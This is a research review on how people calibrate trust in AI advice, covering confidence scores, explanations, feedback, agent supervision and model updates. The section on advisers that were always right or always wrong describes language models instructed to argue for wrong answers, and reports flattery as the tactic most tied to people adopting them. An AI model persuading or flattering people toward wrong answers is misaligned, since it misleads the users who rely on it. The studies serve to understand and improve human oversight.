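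Calibration may still be useful. Participants could hardly have noticed an error of 9 points over 20 cases, because chance alone produces differences of that size. If people follow well and poorly calibrated probabilities equally closely, the well-calibrated ones should lead to better decisions, but the experiments did not compare decision quality.

Nizri and colleagues also tried exaggerating the probabilities. Prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks, holds that people treat likely events as less likely than they are and unlikely events as more likely. The researchers reversed the theory's formula to try to cancel this out. With their settings, a true chance of 80% appeared as more than 90%, and a true chance of 20% as about 13%. People's decisions then followed the displayed probabilities more closely, although their trust ratings did not change. Part of this effect could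 arise because probabilities that are further apart are easier to respond to consistently. A team that exaggerates its scores will mislead anyone who takes them literally, and users may relearn what the numbers mean as they see more outcomes.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right on half of those with high certainty and half of those with low certainty, which made the certainty figure useless as a guide. People still used the model's verdict more often when certainty was high (63% of the time) than when it was low (47%). With only eight claims, the confident verdicts might also have looked more convincing for other reasons.

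In the second study, *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players in matches where each team had two AI teammates. The team gave an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing by confidence was little better than chance. Different developers had built the 16 AIs, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Teams seem to have realised this, since they cited confidence as the reason for only 2.2% of their revisions.

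### Explanations

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a bar chart in place of the confidence score, similar to the chart in the explainable active learning experiment. People switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of model confidence, as they did with no extra information. Their final accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

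In theory, participants could have worked out the model's confidence from the chart by adding up the bars for and against. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning instead looked at whether the main reasons made sense. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it is a sensible reason whether the prediction is right or wrong.

This result is compatible with Ghai and colleagues' finding that participants trusted an early-stage model less when they saw its charts. Unlike that model, a finished one has mostly sensible coefficients, so its charts look reasonable even when a particular prediction is wrong. Such charts may therefore help people reject a bad model without helping them reject a good model's mistakes.

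Explanations can also increase trust in both right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deceptive reviews, in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers whether or not they were correct. Accuracy still rose, because the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people were right 51% of the time. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in trust could have done harm.

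*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that interfaces with explanations raised people's understanding and trust, and that these increases partly accounted for a rise in over-reliance. People who found the explanations useful corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right, but also gave up more of their own right answers when it was wrong.

Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice made people slightly more confident, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, confidence rose over the course of each decision, but accuracy was 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% after people also saw an explanation. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the one-point drop is not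 meaningful, although a large benefit from the explanations is unlikely.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But higher trust does not necessarily mean better calibration. A meta-analysis could assess calibration by pooling how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, but many studies do not report these rates.

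All of these explanations were local. A global explanation might show new users where the model is strong and weak before they see any errors. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied a display that combined both types. It showed a map of a whole set of handwritten digits, coloured by how uncertain the model was about each one, alongside some individual digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain".

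A hundred people used the display to compare two models with the same stated accuracy. They put more trust in the model with fewer uncertain digits, by about half a standard deviation. Newen and colleagues count this as successful calibration because they had trained the other model without a standard safeguard against overfitting. But participants had no evidence that the other model made more mistakes. A model can be certain and wrong, so a user who chooses based on certainty alone may choose badly.

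The experiment could not show whether the map or the individual digits worked better, because everyone who saw one also saw the other. When asked what they had relied on, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual digits. The display was no more satisfying or trusted than accuracy figures alone, which a separate group of 96 people saw. Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the display more, but that difference is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

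### Known limits

In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, 418 people in the UK received one of five introductions to a classifier before using it. The sample matched the population by sex, age and region. All participants learned the system's overall accuracy in plain terms, and then saw:

- no example predictions,
- two examples where the classifier was confident,
- two examples where it was unconfident,
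- one example of each, or
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could change the prediction a lot.

Each person then judged 15 lesions from one of five case sets. For every lesion, a panel showed the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a map of the areas that most influenced the score, and a reliability score. The reliability score was low if the image was unlike the classifier's training images. Every set included some confident mistakes by the classifier and some cases where the scores and the map conflicted.

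The only reliable difference was between people who saw the limits and people who saw no examples, and it appeared only in their ratings of individual cases. A 30-item trust questionnaire at the end showed a difference, but it was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for people's earlier attitudes to AI and other background differences. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

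Surprisingly, people who saw the classifier's limits trusted its individual predictions more, at about 73% on average, compared with 67% among people who saw no examples. They may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or felt that they understood the system. Neither average differed significantly from the classifier's accuracy on the cases participants saw, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was an improvement. Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limits affects calibration, but they call the differences inconsistent because they depended on which performance measure was used as the benchmark.

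The comparison also combines two changes, because people who saw the limits had seen examples too. To isolate the effect of the limits, we can compare these people with those who saw the same kind of examples but no limits. Trust differed by only about 2 points between the two groups, which was not significant.

The introduction also mattered far less than the case set, as the section on measurement described. The study found no sign that practice helps. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case in one analysis but showed no reliable decline in another. This was a weak test, however, because participants never learned which predictions were correct and so had little to learn from, and the researchers could not fit a dependable model of how calibration changed over the 15 cases.

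The limit that participants saw was hard to apply. They could not rotate or blur the 15 images themselves, so knowing that the classifier was sensitive to such changes did not show them which predictions to doubt. A limit is more useful if people can tell when it applies. The mail filter in the earlier example has trouble with emails from colleagues, which users can recognize by the sender.

### Checkable and merely plausible explanations

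The same reasoning may explain why some explanations help and others do not. An explanation is checkable if the user can compare part of it with something she knows or can see, and the comparison would probably come out differently if the answer were wrong. An explanation that would look equally good whether the answer was right or wrong is merely plausible.

In one trivia match, teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The first had reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but anyone who knew the two atomic numbers could find the error.

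A faithful explanation reflects how the model really reached its answer, which is different from being checkable. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility and from utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal. Sun warns that a readable but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence. But faithfulness is not enough. The income charts may have represented the model's reasons well, yet they did not help people find its mistakes. A user could also check a calculation that had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer.

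*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) supports the distinction. Factory workers inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists checked chest X-rays for lesions, both with an AI's help. Both groups did better when the AI also highlighted the suspicious area of the image. These experts could judge for themselves whether that area contained a defect or lesion. The highlighting might do little for someone who does not know what a defect or lesion looks like. An explanation that one user can check can therefore be merely plausible to another, which would also explain why Ghai and colleagues' charts helped only knowledgeable people.

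The trivia study supports the distinction only in part. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested which predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that the team would choose it. Grounding in evidence, such as specific clues from the question, was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited such clues. But teams also tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, and these features were much poorer signs of a correct answer. People may respond to explanations that look checkable without checking them. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the better-grounded ones might have accompanied easier questions.

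The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the distinction. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict and certainty, and could open two documents the model had relied on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group got no explanation, a second got reasons for the verdict, and a third got reasons for the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of reasons referred to passages in the documents, so participants could check them.

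| Display | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdicts. The figures convert to a d′, the sensitivity measure described earlier, of about 1.0 for each display, so the explanations did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

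People who saw explanations opened fewer documents and did about as well. One interpretation is that all three groups could already check the verdicts against the documents, and the explanations only made some people less likely to do so. If so, access to evidence is what matters. The experiment cannot confirm this because every group had the documents. Testing it would have required a fourth group with explanations but no documents.

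Even with the documents available, people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Some judged the documents by superficial signs, so evidence can also seem plausible without being reliable. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and several participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

Where the evidence appears also matters. In this experiment, the documents appeared in the same window as the verdict, and almost everyone opened at least one. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In one of those studies, answers with sources still reduced over-reliance, perhaps because people judged the answers by the names of the sources. Judging answers this way works only if the cited source supports the answer.

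The distinction fits most of these results, but no experiment has tested it directly. It also overlaps with expertise, since people who knew the task well benefited most clearly. A direct test would give experts and beginners the same AI answers with explanations of similar length and style. For a random half of the wrong answers, the explanation would contain an error that participants could check, such as a misquoted document. If the distinction holds, participants should reject those answers more often than the other wrong ones, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

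### Putting the displays together

A team can combine these displays, since they can complement one another. For the mail filter, the team should measure accuracy on recent emails like the user's own and state how many were tested. It could also show the filter's record on emails the user has checked, along with how many she has checked, so that she doesn't read too much into a short run. Confidence scores are worth showing if the team has compared them with actual results and if users know things about their emails that the filter does not. The best limits to disclose are those that users can recognise from the email itself, such as its language or sender.

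Explanations should direct users to something they can verify. An email filter could explain a warning with "The sender's name is your bank's, but the address belongs to a different company," which the user can check by looking at the address. "This looks like a typical scam" is plausible but gives the user nothing specific to check. Checking takes effort, so the filter might show such details only for doubtful emails.

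Before launch, the team should test the display on a sample that includes plenty of the filter's mistakes. If the display makes users 10 percentage points less likely to follow the filter's verdicts, whether those verdicts are right or wrong, it has probably just made them more suspicious. With a filter that is right 80% of the time, they would follow 8 fewer right verdicts in every 100 emails and only 2 fewer wrong ones.

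## What people learn from repeated use

After launch, a model may stay the same for months while its users see more and more of its work. But in everyday use, they often don't find out which answers were right. Unless they do, they can't recognize the errors that should reduce excessive trust or the successes that should build trust where it is too low.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

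In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on how an adviser's track record affects how much people rely on it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

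In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether she switched. Participants with outcome feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many switched to the language model's answer in the fifth:

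| Experiment | Participant's confidence before the fifth conversation | Outcome feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | High | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People relied more on advisers with better records when they received feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on reliance, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. The third experiment avoided this problem by assigning feedback at random.

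In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser was always wrong about it. The 67% who followed an adviser with a perfect record therefore gave up a right answer. Their trust matched the adviser's record, but it left them exposed to the adviser's first error.

People could partly tell good advice from bad without feedback. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before any adviser had a record, 84% of those who disagreed with a true argument came to accept it, compared with 57% for a false one. At the end of the second experiment, participants also estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, but this did not affect whose advice they followed. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude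 that the adviser was unreliable. The skin-lesion study, whose participants never learned the correct diagnoses, also found no clear learning.

The design also kept participants from judging the adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them, as people often can. Participants had been wrong on exactly half of the first four questions, and the adviser disagreed with them on half. Outside the laboratory, a user might be right on 80% of two-choice questions in her own field. If her errors are independent of the adviser's, she will agree on about 74% of questions with an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and on about 56% with one that is right 60% of the time. She could notice that difference without feedback, though it would take dozens of questions.

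### Can trust rise as well as fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than gain it. In their fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser instead of a language model. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% of those with a language model adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human. After the model had given four correct answers in a row, 90% adopted its answer, which was not a significant increase. When the model's earlier answers had been a mix of right and wrong, the share fell to 55%.

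This pattern is partly a ceiling effect, because a rate of 83% cannot rise much. Reliance had more room to rise in the third experiment, where participants began with their own confident answer. They followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time if they had seen its successes confirmed and 38% if they had not. With about 50 people per group, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Good records therefore seem to increase reliance when reliance starts low enough.

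The advisers were also extreme. If a real assistant were right 90% of the time, 59% of users would see no error in five conversations. Users who trusted it too much would take far longer to find out than people whose adviser was always wrong. The conversations were short, averaging little over a minute in the first experiment, and nobody earned money for correct answers. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. Months of use could teach people more than five conversations, if they learn how the advice turned out.

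*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence that feedback can raise reliance on a good model. Across two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. After seeing the estimate of a model that was right about 79% of the time, they could revise their own. Some also saw which features influenced the model's estimates, either overall or for that couple, and some learned what the couple had decided.

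The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who moves from 40% to 55% when the AI estimates 70% gives its estimate a weight of 0.5. The weight is 1 if she moves to 70% and 0 if she stays at 40%.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had no reliable effect, with or without feedback. But feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not significant in the second experiment. One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went beyond the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People often moved away after following the AI on one couple and finding that their own first estimate had been better. A model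 that is right 79% of the time will often disappoint people in this way, so one such case is weak evidence against it.

In one study, explanations did affect how trust followed accuracy. Kahr and colleagues, in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), had people estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from either a very accurate model or a less accurate one. People trusted the accurate model more, and their reported trust in it rose over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised it for the accurate model. Developers would want explanations to have this effect, but each person used only one model, so the study does not show that explanations help someone notice a change.

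### Relearning what a confidence score means

Experience can also teach people to interpret a misleading confidence score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score was useful.

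Each participant completed 50 trials with one of four AIs. All four were right half the time, but they expressed their confidence differently:

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
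| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, and ended up about as accurate as people who used the standard AI. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that has two main parameters. The bias, b, is how much a person trusts the AI whatever its score. The sensitivity, w, is how strongly she responds to the score. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance she gives it of being right, then

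log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

After each trial, she compares v with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then adjusts both parameters in proportion to her error:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, determine how much one outcome changes a user's trust. They can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

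Here is one update by hand. The average participant began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose she is using the overconfident AI, and it gives a wrong answer with 70% confidence.

1. The log-odds of 70% are log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.
2. Her own log-odds that the AI is right are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.19, so v is 77%.
3. The AI is wrong, so her error is 0 − 0.77 = −0.77.
4. In this group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for bias and 0.05 for sensitivity. Her bias falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25, and her sensitivity to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66.
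5. The next time the AI reports 70%, her log-odds are 0.25 + 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.81, so v is 69%.

One error has lowered her estimate by 8 points. Her estimate is still much too high, because this AI's answers at 70% confidence are right only about a quarter of the time. Four such errors in a row would bring her estimate below 50%.

The same parameters imply that, at the start, the average participant thought the AI more likely right than wrong if its score was above about 30%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, that threshold had risen to about 66%. The best threshold was about 75%, so people had corrected most of the bias.

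With reversed scores, w has to become negative, because a high score now means that the AI is probably wrong. In this group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning that they were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The average sensitivity of those who failed had dropped to almost exactly zero, so they had stopped using the score but had not learned to use it in reverse. Those who succeeded adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast after the AI's errors.

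These conditions made learning easy because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Their AUC was above 0.99, compared with the 0.71 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes as typical for language models. At 0.71, users would learn much less from a single outcome about what a score means. Even so, the result suggests that a consistent bias in a confidence score does less lasting damage than one might fear, as long as users find out the answers. The bias would do more lasting damage if it changed with each new version.

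### Beliefs that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows that hardly anyone may fit the average pattern, in which people learn from feedback but too slowly. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people used AI for help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each task. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future.

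In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change at all. Biswas and colleagues compared people's changes with those of an ideal learner, who treats her initial belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases:

new estimate = (S × initial estimate + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here S is the number of earlier cases the initial belief is worth. On average, people moved 0.49 points for every point that the ideal learner moved. In the trials where people changed their estimate, the figure was 0.95. The overall average is lower because it includes trials in which people left their estimate unchanged. For example, if the ideal learner would lower her estimate by 6 points, and one person lowers theirs by 6 while another leaves theirs alone, the average change is 3 points, although neither person made a change of 3.

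A person may have learned from an outcome even if she leaves her estimate unchanged. If her initial belief is 80% and S is 10, one success should raise it only to 82%, and she may not bother to move a slider by 2 points. One failure should lower it to 73%, which is harder to ignore. In the data, people were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was further from what they expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that the figure of 0.95 comes from trials selected because people reacted, so it doesn't measure how well people learn in general.

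Rounding is only part of the explanation. Some participants never changed their estimate over the 30 trials, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates stayed an average of about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while the other participants' average error fell from 31 points to 21 over a task. Need for cognition, knowledge of AI and a general tendency to trust automation did not predict who would keep the same estimate throughout a task.

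The 61% who followed the unhelpful adviser in the first experiment may have held a strong prior belief in AI rather than failed to learn from the feedback. Under the formula, a student with S = 10 who initially expects the adviser to be right 80% of the time should still expect it to be right 57% of the time after four errors in a row. Following its advice is then reasonable if she has no idea of the answer to the next question. With S = 2, she should expect 27% and reject the advice.

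### First impressions and missing evidence

What people see first could matter a lot if they start with firm beliefs. Nourani and colleagues tested this by varying whether users saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw the strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied on the system too readily. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. In a follow-up, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani and colleagues noted that the first study had not considered users' expertise or followed their trust over time, and set out to examine both.

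Early errors mattered much less in the face-detection experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, whose participants could check each photograph themselves. A first impression may last longest when it leads people to stop using the system. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants could decide each one themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its answer. The AI was right on 16 of the 20. After each decision, participants learned whether it was correct, so they got evidence about the AI only when they delegated.

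This makes under-trust harder to correct than over-trust. Someone who lets the AI judge every mushroom will see its four errors, but someone who never does will see none of its 16 successes and can go on believing it is useless. Similarly, a lawyer who tries an AI research tool twice, catches an invented case and stops using it may not notice if the tool later improves.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also found that people did not always delegate to an AI they said they trusted. This can be reasonable. A correct decision earned the same points, and a wrong one lost the same points, whether the person or the AI made it, so delegating made sense only if the AI was more likely to be right. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time should decide for herself even if she correctly believes that the AI is right 80% of the time.

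### Studies lasting several days

All these experiments took place in a single session. Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people for seven days while they studied new texts with a simulated assistant. People took a faulty recommendation as a breach of trust. There was also a trend towards people finding the assistant more trustworthy if it offered explanations, even if they never opened them. Those users took the offer as a sign of openness, and offering poor explanations would presumably have the same effect on them.

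Bernardo and Seva (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 103 people to identify species in 25 photographs a day for three days with help from an AI that explained its suggestions. On the first day, people's trust depended strongly on how useful they found the explanations. By the third day, that link was less than a third as strong. The link between trust and the feelings the explanations aroused had hardly changed. In interviews, participants said they studied the explanations closely at first and later used them as a quick cue.

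Bernardo and Seva advise developers to focus on the emotional effect of explanations in products that people use for a long time. That might keep trust high, but their paper does not report how accurate the AI was, so it is unclear whether higher trust would have been better. If people stop reading explanations after two days, that may be a reason for the opposite advice. A mail filter, for example, should save its detailed explanations for unusual emails.

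Both studies are short compared with the time people spend with a real product, and their results include only participants who kept going. Bernardo and Seva excluded 20 of their 123 recruits, mostly for dropping out, and some of those 20 may have been the people who liked the AI least.

### How experienced users supervise AI agents

Software developers now hand long tasks to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions such as editing files and running tests. Logs from these agents cover far more experience than any experiment. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted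 the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

The two trends fit together if experienced users have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. This would be a sensible form of trust, high in general but lower where errors do more harm.

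But the rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked, according to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the agent was improving and that people were giving it more ambitious tasks.

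Comparing new and experienced users can also mislead because some people stop using the system. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If 50 of the other 80 quit, the share of automatic approvers rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), even though nobody has changed how they approve actions.

Even data that followed the same people would not show whether their trust was calibrated, unless it also showed which approved actions were right and which stopped actions were wrong. A user who interrupts 9% of the time might be catching most of the agent's mistakes, or might be stopping good work and missing the mistakes.

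Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) relates delegation to results in about 400,000 sessions. The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert and 5 for each from a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. People who gave the agent more freedom therefore also got better results. But expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool, and a Claude model judged both expertise and success from transcripts. The study had no data on whether anyone used the code afterwards.

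*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that some developers also record what they learn by updating the instruction files that guide the agent in later tasks. Such a file may preserve a lesson better than memory does, and colleagues can share it. It can also preserve a lesson that is out of date. For example, it may still contain an instruction never to let the agent work on the database, even though a new version can do so safely.

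### Feedback when the truth arrives late or never

In the experiments that found learning, people were told the correct answer within seconds. Jones and colleagues observe that such quick feedback is unusual in practice. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

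If the outcome takes time to emerge, the software should store the AI's answer, its confidence and the user's decision, then show all three once the outcome is known. A running total such as "right on 41 of the 50 cases settled this year" would help people avoid overreacting to the latest case. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing such summaries on people whose beliefs do not change after single outcomes. There is some reason to expect summaries to help, since a single screen summarising 20 predictions changed how much people relied on the model in experiments by Yin and colleagues.

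To total the AI's results, the lender should count all loans from a period long enough ago that nearly every one has ended. The lender may learn that a loan is bad when the borrower misses a payment in the third month, but can't know that a loan is good until the borrower has repaid it all. Counting only the loans settled so far would therefore include too many bad ones and make the AI look worse than it is.

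Some outcomes become known only if somebody acts. If a doctor and an AI agree that a mole is harmless, nobody takes a sample, and a shared mistake may stay hidden for years. A hospital can have specialists re-examine a random selection of cases, including those where the doctor overruled the AI. If the selection left out the overruled cases, doctors who trust the AI too little would never see what they had missed.

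When users never find out whether the AI was right, an organisation can give them similar questions whose answers it already knows. A law firm might include 50 research questions that its partners have already answered in a new user's first weeks of work, and reveal the answer after each one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its score on 50 questions is about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct a badly mistaken impression of its accuracy. The questions would have to be as hard as the firm's current work, because easier ones would teach people to trust the AI too much. A trial would have to test whether people apply the lesson to their own cases.

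Users' ratings of answers are a poor substitute for any of this, because a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the conversation. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with people adopting the adviser's answer.

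## Replacing the model with a new version

The better a person knows where a model fails, the more she can lose when its developers replace it, because the new version may make fewer mistakes but make them in cases she has stopped checking.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which discharged patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients.

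Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version made 50 errors, all on the other 800 patients. She also assessed those patients herself and caught every error. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, and she accepts all 20. Her wrong decisions rise from 0 to 20, even though the AI makes fewer errors. A colleague who accepts every prediction would go from 50 wrong decisions to 20.

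This kind of update therefore does the most harm to users who had learned when to rely on the old version. Telling them the new accuracy would not prevent that harm. The doctor could correctly raise her estimate of the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98% and still make 20 more wrong decisions.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well a new version preserves the old one's successes:

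compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the example, the old version is right on 950 of the 1,000 cases and the new one on 980. If all 20 of the new version's errors are on cases the old one got right, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. If they are all on cases the old one also got wrong, the score is 950/950, or 1.

A score of 0.98 is the lowest possible with these accuracies, even though it looks high. We would also expect this score if the two versions' errors were unrelated, since the new version would then be right on about 98% of the cases the old version got right. A team should therefore compare the score with the new version's accuracy. If the two are about equal, the new version is no more reliable on cases the old version got right than on other cases.

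The score also does not depend on where the new errors fall. If the 20 errors were spread evenly over the 950 cases the old version got right, only about 4 would involve elderly patients. The doctor would then accept about 4 wrong predictions instead of 20, but the score would be the same.

Bansal and colleagues also define an update as compatible with an individual user if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. By this definition, new errors on younger patients would not make the update incompatible for the doctor, because she checks those patients anyway. But developers with many users rarely know what each of them trusts, so the general score is easier to use.

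### An update in the middle of a task

Bansal and colleagues used a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test the effect of updates. Workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or have the correct answer computed. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. Accepting every verdict would therefore earn nothing on average.

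The correct answers were random, so nobody could learn to do the task without help. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as always misjudging blue squares, and workers could learn it because they saw the result of every decision. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now misjudged only some of the objects covered by the old rule, such as small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on objects it had judged correctly before.

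Workers did better after a compatible update. Those who got an incompatible one did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed 80% accurate, because they had to learn a new rule. Their results eventually levelled off again.

The payments show how much was at stake. A worker who had fully learned the first rule would earn 3.2 cents per object. If all of Marvin's errors moved to objects she trusted and she kept following the old rule, she would earn

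(65 × 4 − 15 × 16) / 100 = 0.2 cents

per object. Once she had learned the new rule, she would earn 3.4 cents. The improvement was therefore worth at most 0.2 cents per object, while failing to notice the change could cost 3 cents.

The game made relearning easy, since the errors followed a simple rule and the results were immediate. The doctor would have to wait to see whether each patient came back, and might make many wrong decisions in the meantime. But many users never learn where a model fails, as earlier sections described, so an incompatible update harms them less.

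### Training a new version to keep old successes

Ordinary training doesn't take the previous version into account. To see how much this matters, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, the first on 200 cases and the second on 5,000. The second model was always better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

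Updates to mature models should rarely score as low as 0.40. At that score, the new model can be at least as accurate as the old one only if the old one was right on at most 62.5% of cases, and people relying on a model that weak would have had trouble even without the update.

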